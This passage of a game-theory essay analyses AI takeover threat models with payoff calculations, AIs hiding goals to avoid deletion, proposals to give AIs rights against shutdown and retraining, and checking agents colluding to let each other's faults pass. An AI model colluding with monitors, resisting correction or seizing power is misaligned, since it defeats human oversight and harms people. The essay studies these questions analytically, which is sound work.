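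Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, are more hopeful about agents that always cooperate. They cite models and an experiment in which a few steadfast cooperators stabilised cooperation among everyone else. Their disagreement with Hintze and Adami is mostly about how people behave. Suppose that Ann and Ben each contribute the average of what the other three gave in the last round, Dan gives nothing, and an AI agent takes Carol's place and always gives 20. Ann's and Ben's contributions then settle at 10 instead of falling to zero. The agent helps because Ann and Ben respond to what others do. It would not raise contributions from players who care only about money, like those in Hintze and Adami's model.

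### Copies, readable programs, resets and spare names

AI agents differ from people in some ways that change the game itself. For example, a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent. Suppose Ann is an AI agent, and a share p of her partners are copies of her that will choose exactly as she does, while the rest always defect. If she cooperates, she averages 3p. If she defects, everyone defects and she gets 1. Cooperating is better if p is above 1/3, even in a single round.

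Philosophers disagree about whether Ann should reason this way, because her choice doesn't cause her copies' choices, and she gets more by defecting whatever they do. This problem doesn't arise for the developer, whose one decision about the design determines what every copy does. But copies don't necessarily cooperate, since they can also choose alike by both defecting. Tewolde's models also defected against themselves in single rounds.

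A single update can turn every copy of an AI agent from a reciprocator into a defector at once, whereas most of the models of evolution assume that players change one at a time. Han and colleagues note that models of mixed populations usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them.

Programs can also read one another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which Ann and Ben each submit a program that sees the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

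*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and Ann and Ben get 3 each. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing only their own program, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even when the prisoner's dilemma is played only once. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. As in the folk theorem, many other outcomes can be equilibria, including mutual defection.

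This program is brittle, because one extra space in Ben's text would make it defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one. With a small probability, say 10 per cent, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise. It averages 1.4, which is less than a cooperator gets.

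Today's language models can't do this reliably. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers, and Ben would also need proof that the program he was shown is the one that runs. A mediator is a practical substitute. It can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. But whoever operates the mediator has to be honest, as did the law merchant's judge.

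Resetting an agent's memory weakens reciprocity. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play grim trigger, and that after a share m of rounds Ben's owner erases his memory and the two start afresh. Any punishment lasts only until the next reset, so Ann keeps cooperating only if w(1 − m), rather than w, is at least the usual threshold of 1/2. At w = 0.9, cooperation survives if the resets follow no more than four rounds in nine. If the owner erases Ben's memory after every round, Ben never remembers what Ann did and can't punish her for it. She may also be able to try one offer after another on fresh copies of Ben until he accepts one that cheats him.

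An agent can also open many accounts. If new accounts are free, a cheat can take 5 points from each partner and then switch to an account with no record. To deter this, there has to be either a fee for new accounts of at least the 2 points gained by cheating, or a trial period for newcomers like the opening rounds of defection in the model of players who can restart. A cheat with a thousand accounts can also have them vouch for one another. Reputation among AI agents therefore depends on a register that ties every account to an owner who can be penalized.

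### Whom the cooperation serves

Most of these remedies would make AI agents better at cooperating with each other, which is the aim of most research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that mediators and contracts work without requiring any agent to value the other players' welfare. They also don't require agents to value the welfare of anyone outside the game, so two rival shops' pricing programs could run a cartel at the customers' expense.

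Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work, and each scores better when the other reports no faults. Each can report the faults it finds or let them pass. If they will be checking each other for months, letting faults pass can be self-enforcing, like the informal truces in the trenches of the First World War. Keeping up this arrangement is easier still if the agents are copies of each other or can read each other's programs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that AI agents had helped one another in ways their developers had not authorised.

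The company is then like the prosecutor in Tucker's story, who wants the prisoners to defect. Putting them in separate cells helps him much less if they know that they think alike.

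## Whether people and more capable AIs could hold each other to a bargain

A company that catches two AI agents covering for each other can switch them off, but Step 6 also has to hold for AIs that nobody can easily switch off. For them, it depends on an assumption behind the first five steps, that each party can help or hurt the other. Ann cooperates with Ben because he can help her and can hurt her if she cheats. If he could do neither, the account would give her no reason to treat him well.

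Hobbes thought that all human beings met this condition. He argued in *Leviathan* that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. A strong man is vulnerable while he sleeps, so he too gains from peace.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a case without this rough equality, in which rational creatures live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Hume thought this was plainly our position towards animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and had thrown off all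 restraints of justice and even of humanity.

In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1980) points out that children make none of society's rules but can still have rights under them, so the strong can extend their rules to those who had no say in them. Baier thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak can't depend on this. Children can usually count on parents who love them, and they grow up. If AIs became much more capable than people, we would be the weak party, and the AIs would need some reason to include us. Developers could try to give them one by making them care about people. The writers discussed here mostly ask what would happen if that at least partly failed and an AI had goals of its own.

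### When one side can end the game

An AI that seizes power does more than cheat in one round, because afterwards nobody can punish it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI gets 3 points a round as long as it and people cooperate. If it tries to seize power, it succeeds with probability q and gets 5 points in every later round. If it fails, people shut it down and it gets nothing. Trying is worth 5q/(1 − w) and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − w), so the AI does at least as well by cooperating only if

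q ≤ 3/5.

The continuation probability, w, cancels out because the gain from cheating here lasts as long as the cooperation it replaces. In the ordinary repeated dilemma, a player who cheats gains only once.

| Chance of success (q) | Seizing power, w = 0.9 | Cooperating, w = 0.9 | Seizing power, w = 0.99 | Cooperating, w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 250 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
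| 0.7 | 35 | 30 | 350 | 300 |

A longer future can even make seizing power more attractive to the AI. Suppose the fighting would also destroy things worth 10 points to it. With a 0.7 chance of success, seizing power brings the AI an average of half a point more per round than cooperating. Over the ten rounds it can expect at w = 0.9, that adds up to 5 points, less than the 10 it would lose in the fighting. Over a hundred rounds it adds up to 50 points, which more than makes up for the loss. The damage deters this AI only if w is below 0.95.

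The bargain is more likely to hold if q, the AI's chance of seizing power successfully, is lower or if cooperation is worth more to the AI. If trade with people raised the AI's payoff for cooperating from 3 points to 4, it would gain by trying to seize power only if q were above 4/5. If trade raised that payoff above 5, it wouldn't try even if it were certain to succeed.

An AI's chances of winning a confrontation can also change. One that would win with probability 0.3 today but expects 0.9 in a few years does best to cooperate for now, so people can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do later. People can work this out too, and may strike while they would still win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this confrontation as a single round. If the AI does at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, then in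 the only equilibrium people strike pre-emptively and the AI fights.

### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the payoffs by giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies already have. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider AIs of very roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Such an AI could fight people with some hope of winning, but it couldn't be sure of winning without heavy losses. Their first model is the standard prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs multiplied by a thousand.

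| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People can "attack" in this sense without weapons, by shutting the AI down or retraining it to want something else. Present law allows this because the AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to replace it. The company gets the benefit, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back, since the police and perhaps the army would side with the owner. An AI that foresees this does best to attack first. Threatening it with penalties adds no deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

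These payoffs are assumptions. Salib and Goldstein say that other games might fit, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses a stag hunt instead, which makes trust the main problem. The paper finds little basis for trust today because even developers can't see what an AI's goals are, and AIs have no reason to think people are looking after their welfare and no recourse against people who break their word.

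A treaty in which each side promises not to attack would not solve the problem, because a side that broke it and won would also have eliminated the courts, leaving nobody to enforce it.

People could instead give AIs a right not to be deleted, while still making them work mostly for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI then gets 1,500 points and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so there is peace. But this peace is fragile. People have to give the AI more than 1,000 points and still keep more than 3,000, which they can't do if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Whatever the AI gains, people lose, so the AI has to expect people to take the right back one day. And if people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by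 attacking them.

Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. People might trade an AI computing time for a new vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the AI can sue and be sued, breaking a contract earns only 2 points, so both sides do better by keeping it and earning 3. A court can enforce a deal of this size even though it couldn't enforce a peace treaty. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

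The AI would also need a right to own property, or its developer could take its earnings. It would need to be able to sue people who damaged it, or they could get what they wanted by threatening it. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcaster Daniel Filan suggests that reputation might provide much of this protection without courts. Salib answers that reputation works best in small communities where the same people keep dealing with each other. He suggests that even Apple would struggle if it had no legal recourse when somebody emptied its bank accounts.

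### How much the trade model proves

The figure of 1,667 deals does not account for the chance that trade will end. If w, the chance of another deal, is 0.999 after each deal, the AI can expect a total of only 3,000 points from trade, so it does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, only increase the number of deals needed. With their payoffs, that is true only if w is above 0.9994.

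A more serious difficulty is that the prize for attacking is always 5,000, however long the game lasts. In the seizure calculation, the winner keeps benefiting, so a longer future doesn't protect anyone. The fixed prize makes sense if an AI that had won would soon use up what it had taken, but much less sense if it could use people's land, power stations and computers to produce more for as long as it liked. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI that destroyed people would lose the value of their work, so their case depends on how much that work would be worth.

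Even if both sides gain from peace, each has to believe that the other will keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game with rights is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If the whole future of trade is worth 5,001 points to the AI, it should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that people won't attack. If trade is worth 6,000, it has to be 50 per cent sure, and at 14,000 only 10 per cent. They therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are weak. People would be giving something up at that stage, so granting rights would be a more believable sign of good intentions than a promise.

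They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, the two sides were human, and neither could expect to become a thousand times more productive than the other.

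Property might also make AIs more dangerous, since a rich AI could buy weapons or improve itself until it was sure to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it, though they admit that the delay could make it deadlier. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would give them no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI with money and customers has something to lose, so people could enforce such rules with fines. Their reply depends on war being practically certain without rights. If people could have kept a particular AI under control without granting it rights, then making it rich adds a new danger.

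War would also destroy resources, so both sides could gain from a bargain. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from war and people could expect 8. Some peaceful division would still be better for both, but people might have to accept little more than 8 per cent, and still less the next time if the AI had grown stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could improve their position by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose, which would hurt an AI much more than it hurt them.

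### What people would have to sell

Even if AIs become better than people at every kind of work, they could still have reason to hire people. The standard economic argument for this is *comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but she would give up $500 of legal work by doing the taxes herself, so she hires the accountant.

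An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers could look after its own computers better than people can, but any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for the search. It might therefore hire people to do the repairs and give them something it could produce easily in return, such as a vaccine formula. On this argument, the better the AI becomes at finding primes, the more it gains by leaving other work to people.

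The lawyer is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. If it is short of chips, it can keep people around without giving any up, because people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage shows that an AI gains more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. Suppose a person's work saves an AI $20 of computing a day, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $50 a day to it. The AI can make at most $20 a day by trading with this person and $50 by taking the land and energy. Even if the AI takes nothing, it will never pay people more than it would cost to do the work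 itself, and as machines become cheaper, that amount could fall below the price of food.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might build working fusion reactors, after which energy would be plentiful and chips would be scarce again. That could happen, but making chips also takes energy, materials and land, and an AI with enough time could turn more of all three into chips, including what people were using. The reply is therefore more convincing for a period when chip factories can't keep up with demand than for the long run, and they say only that human work could stay valuable for a very long time.

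### An AI that nobody can punish

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops the assumption that people can hurt the AI. Thompson's AI cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people mine. If it steals all their zinc, they have little reason to mine more, so it may do better to tax them, taking only part of the zinc each year. Suppose stealing everything earns the AI 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, while taxing earns it 3 a round. It prefers to tax if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger, but people don't have to threaten anything.

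If there are several such AIs, people may be able to move to one that takes less. If an AI has only one chance to take people's zinc, they can mine just enough for themselves until it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst can happen only if people can't punish the AI or get away from it, and the AI cares little about the future. Developers who make AIs short-sighted, hoping to keep them from seeking power, could therefore make a powerful one more destructive.

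This safety is modest, because a ruler who taxes people this way leaves them just enough to keep them working, and Thompson accepts that such an AI might be a slave-owner. The argument also works only if the AI's income falls after it steals. If the AI could take over the mines and run them with machines, it might keep getting 5 points a round instead of 1, in which case it wouldn't settle for 3, however patient it was. Thompson responds that people would still have a comparative advantage in mining, so this argument has the same weakness as Salib and Goldstein's.

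### Whether the law would go on protecting people

Other writers think that people could be safe even if nobody wanted their work. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared a future run by far more capable robots to a foreign country where one might retire. Retirees have little to offer an employer, and they don't need the locals to share their values as long as the law that keeps the peace among the locals also protects foreigners' savings.

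Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that the first AIs with long-term goals of their own will probably be too weak to take over the world. As long as people can delete them for having the wrong goals, they have a good reason to hide those goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could buy them openly if it were allowed to own money, whereas stealing them might get it switched off. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes that AIs should own the computers they run on and their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI that was safe from people would then find a takeover inefficient. But security removes only one motive for seizing power, since the paperclip AI would still want other people's metal to make more paperclips.

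One critic of Barnett's post objects that an AI will look for ways around the law, whatever the law is. The critic imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead. The authorities would have to catch at least half of such AIs to make the crime unprofitable. Barnett points out that people with very different aims mostly live in peace, and cites Fearon's argument that rational enemies can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The critic answers that the bargain in this case would be a ransom, and the AI could ask for another one five minutes later. The critic also thinks that human societies are peaceful largely because people badly want to fit in, and we can't assume that AIs will. Barnett's argument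 is therefore much stronger for open conflict than for secret crimes.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would have a reason to respect the property of people who are no longer useful. Assadi compares them to the other 49 US states, which don't take Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, though they could change the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would feel safe afterwards, and the economy would collapse. Similarly, if AIs robbed people, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next.

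Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, reply that AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything from people, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief. They expect that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone, and they doubt that there would be many separate AIs. One might get so far ahead that it had no rivals, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue all their goals. They argue that human ownership of nearly everything would be unstable anyway, like a city whose laws gave mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can be fairly sure that the people in such a city would take over, though we can't say when.

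Earlier parts of the theory support the point about the hen. Under the rule of standing, players can refuse to help a cheat without blame, and AIs could follow a rule that let them rob a person without blame. The custom among Binmore's three players likewise protected only insiders. A rule that protects people and a rule that leaves them out could both be self-enforcing, so we can't tell from incentives alone which one AIs would follow.

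How tempting the second rule is depends on how much people own. Suppose ten equally rich AIs could certainly take everything from people and divide it equally. There is some chance that this would destroy all trust in property, and each AI would then lose everything it had.

| Share of all wealth that people own | Each AI's share before | Each AI's share after | The AIs gain if the chance of collapse is below |
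|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Assadi's argument is weakest when people own nearly everything and gets stronger as AIs become richer. People would therefore be safest if AIs were unable to rob them at first and had little reason to by the time they could, so the proposal works better the more slowly AIs overtake people, as Assadi admits. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance that AIs would set off an explosion of progress by improving their own software at only 5 to 10 per cent. Anybody who thinks this is much more likely has less reason to rely on property rights.

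The two sides also disagree about how well AIs could trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs will be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are honest. Such AIs would hardly need a general respect for property to feel safe. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party to a treaty could hide a back door in an AI built jointly to enforce it. Assadi is right about today's networks. But people need to be able to read an AI's goals in order to trust it, and as researchers get better at this, it may also become easier for AIs to trust each other without us.

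The remaining disagreement is about whether robbery would stop at people. Assadi notes that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where settlers with an enormous technical advantage met a people who had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest if a separate, very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts ours, and smaller if many kinds of AI develop inside organisations that also include people.

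Hume's examples suggest a less comforting conclusion. European settlers could take land from American Indians while respecting each other's title deeds, and in many countries married women couldn't own property although their husbands' property was secure. A rule can exclude one group for centuries without the exclusion spreading to others, provided it is easy to tell who belongs to the group. It is hard to see why the other states would stop at Alaskans, who are citizens like the rest, but "human" would be a much clearer boundary.

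Hanson's retired people are safer than their strength alone would make them, partly because they have children and everyone who might rob them expects to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human. Debts and shared ownership might give people some similar protection. If people's pension funds owed money to AIs and held shares in the firms that AIs relied on, cancelling people's claims would hurt some of the AIs too. But AIs that wanted to escape these ties could stop making new ones and wait for the old ones to run out.

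## What AI changes in the bargains between people

AI can upset the bargains that hold a society together even if it has no goals of its own. If every AI does exactly what its owner tells it to, people have to keep bargains only with one another, but those who own or command the AIs may no longer need everyone else.

### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who could then use it to tax them. They argued that the poor could threaten a revolution only occasionally, for example when a slump or a lost war had weakened the government. At such a moment the rich could offer to share their wealth, but the poor had little reason to accept, because they expected the sharing to stop once the danger had passed.

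Suppose the poor get 1 point a year when the rich share nothing and 3 when the rich share as much as they can. The fighting in a revolution would destroy some of the wealth, leaving the poor with 2 points in every year from then on. The poor can revolt in one year out of ten, and w is 0.9. When they get the chance, a revolution is worth 20 points to them. If the rich share only in years when the poor can revolt, the poor can expect 3 points this year and an average of 1.2 in each later year, which is worth 13.8 in total, so they revolt. If the poor get the vote, they can set taxes every year and get 3 points each time, which is worth 30 in total, so they don't revolt.

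The rich can keep the vote to themselves if the threat of revolution is frequent enough. With these numbers, sharing only in dangerous years would satisfy the poor if more than four years in nine were dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, whose workers' movement was large and well organised, had a welfare state before it had a fully democratic government. But fear of revolution can't fully explain why the vote spread. In most countries women won it without threatening a revolution, and parties sometimes extended it because they hoped to gain from the new voters.

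A second explanation is that states need their citizens' taxes, work and military service. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take this argument from the sociologist Charles Tilly. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and a state that also needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

### If states and firms stop needing people

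Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could gradually remove these needs without any AI trying to seize power. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they run on human effort. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for work, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Firms have to please consumers, who have money mainly because other firms need their labour. People also steer the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that the dependence on human effort may matter more than this deliberate steering, and that we underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

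They then argue that AI could replace people in nearly all of this work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, people would have no better job to move to.

The next premise is that competition would force the change even on those who disliked it. A company that kept human managers would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept a human army would fear its neighbours' machines. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture that gives only its author's views, describes the same pressure on owners to hand over control. This is a dilemma with many players, since each gains by handing over control even if all would prefer to keep it. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

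If all this happened, a government could break its bargain with its citizens and lose little. Suppose it could gain 200 points once by seizing their savings, but they would then never work or pay taxes again. If their work brings the government 60 points a year and w is 0.9, it would lose 540 points in later years, so it leaves the savings alone. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and citizens' work brings in only 10 points a year, it would lose 90 points, so it seizes the savings.

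Revolution would also become a weaker threat. In the example of the vote, suppose automated police reduced a revolution's chance of success to 60 per cent, and the poor got nothing if it failed. Revolution would then be worth 12 points to them instead of 20, and the rich could prevent it by sharing only in dangerous years. If the chance of success fell below half, the rich wouldn't have to share at all.

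Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like these for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who lose their jobs while they can still vote might well interrupt it.

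### What oil does to states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that get their revenue from AI. They recommend spreading AI tools that make ordinary people more productive, so that the powerful still have a reason to bargain with them.

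The evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Perhaps oil mostly helps existing autocrats survive, which would fit both results.

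Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had long been a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. The state saves most of its oil revenue in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Norway shows that a government can acquire an enormous new income without breaking its bargain with its citizens. But oil never replaced Norwegian workers. The state still needed its citizens' taxes and their work as nurses, soldiers and officials, so Norway is weak evidence about how a state would behave if it did not need its citizens' taxes or work.

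Qatar comes closer to such a state, at least in how little it needs its citizens' work, because foreigners do most of the work there. Citizens have little say in government, as the theory predicts. Yet the state gives them free schooling, health care and well-paid jobs, while the migrant workers, whom the economy can't do without, have far fewer rights. This suggests that being needed wins people good treatment only if they can also withhold what others need, which is hard for workers whom the state can deport and replace. A ruler may also look after people whose work he doesn't need, out of loyalty or because he fears them. Obedient AI wouldn't change his loyalty, but it would give him much less reason to fear them.

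### Coups with fewer accomplices

Rulers of oil states still depend on people with guns, who may refuse to fire, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power without such helpers. Suppose a coup needs a hundred people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1 per cent. If AI does the work of ninety of them, that chance rises to about 60 per cent.

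Davidson and colleagues worry about three ways this could happen. A head of state could have AI soldiers and officials built to be openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside a company could train AIs with a secret loyalty that those AIs might pass on to later models they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military systems.

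Proposed remedies include training AIs to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check AIs for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies. Training AIs to refuse could make a coup harder than it is today. Plotters can now look for a police unit that will obey an unlawful order, but they won't find one if every copy of a police AI refuses. But a single change to the AI's training could make every copy obey. This bargain therefore depends on who can change the training and whether others would notice.

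### What might keep the bargain going

People might lose their wages but keep their votes and their capital. A pension fund with shares in AI companies would grow with them, and voters could tax the companies to support people without savings. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think elections might become a formality if politicians relied on AI to tell them what laws to pass and even what the existing law was. Votes and capital also depend on other people, since shareholders need courts to protect their property and voters need officials who will hand over power when they lose.

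AI could help people enforce promises as well as help rulers break them. It could read every government contract and publish any suspicious payment the same day. But discovery deters a government only if it would lose more than it gains. In the savings example, a government certain to be found out would still lose only 90 points and gain 200 by seizing the savings. AI officials that refused to carry out the seizure would do more good, because the government would then gain nothing by ordering it.

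Habit may hold the bargain together for a while after the incentives have gone. Judges and civil servants rarely ask whether the government would profit by ignoring a court, and Norway had such habits long before the oil money arrived. But officials learn these habits from one another. Where AI has taken over the junior posts, fewer people will have the chance to learn them, so the habits could fade within a generation. Habit may therefore protect citizens in the early years of a change to AI, when they can still use their votes and their work to bargain for lasting protection.

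### Rival AI developers

The companies that build AI also face a bargaining problem. Each might like more time to make its models safe but fears that rivals would use the time to get ahead. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they slow down together. He had become alarmed by AI's growing role in building its own successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with the proposal, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), while President Trump dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI could take over.

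According to Step 1, restraint can enforce itself among players who expect to meet again. These companies can expect to meet again, because there are only a few of them and they release new models every few months. Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese.

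AI companies can't easily see one another cheat. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but rivals can't see what a company is training in private. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Suppose two companies have agreed to go slowly, and the standard payoffs apply. If one secretly speeds up, it gets 5 points a round until the other finds out and speeds up too, after which both get 1. If discovery takes k rounds, a company does at least as well by keeping the agreement only if wᵏ is at least 1/2.

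| w | Average rounds left | Longest time to discovery that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 rounds |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 round |

If a round is a month and w is 0.9, cheating has to be detected within six months. To detect it, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to this. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received the full access promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Checking on another country is harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training a new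 AI looks from outside like one answering questions.

The other doubtful condition is that the game continues. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," Trump said in September, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If one side could get so far ahead that nobody ever caught up, the others couldn't punish it afterwards, just as people couldn't punish an AI that had seized power. Even while the race is close, the obvious way to punish a company for speeding up is to speed up too, which increases the danger for everyone.

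### Whether the race is a dilemma or a stag hunt

Many commentators treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, compares it to an arms race in which no one wants to be the first to ease up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that the race can also be a stag hunt, depending on how bad the players think a disaster would be. In their model, two countries can each race to build an AI far more capable than people or pause to make it safe, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

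A simplified version shows how the game changes. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. A country that races always beats one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 point and coming second is worth nothing. If there is a disaster, both countries lose C points. The table gives one country's expected payoffs when its rival pauses.

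| C | It pauses | It races | How sure it must be that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | No confidence is enough |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.65 | 27% |

If C is below 2⅓, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is above 2⅓, each does better by pausing if the other pauses, so they are in a stag hunt. Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier. For example, if coming second were worth 0.3 points, they would be in a stag hunt once C passed 1⅓. Talk of a single winner therefore makes the race harder to stop if the leaders believe it.

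In the full model, when one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei assumes this situation in his essay, because he asks the United States both to slow down and to keep China behind by restricting its supply of chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a disaster.

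But fear can also speed up a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each developer thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Suppose each would lose 10 points in a disaster, and each puts the chance of a safe result at 90 per cent if it builds the AI first and 80 per cent if its rival does. Building it first is then worth an extra point to each, on top of the prize. If each would lose 100 points, it is worth an extra 10.

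The two models give different results because their assumptions differ about what happens if a developer holds back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause removes the danger. In the other, somebody builds the AI anyway, so holding back only changes who does it. A developer that fears the danger will therefore slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same, and otherwise has a reason to hurry.

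### What the developers have agreed

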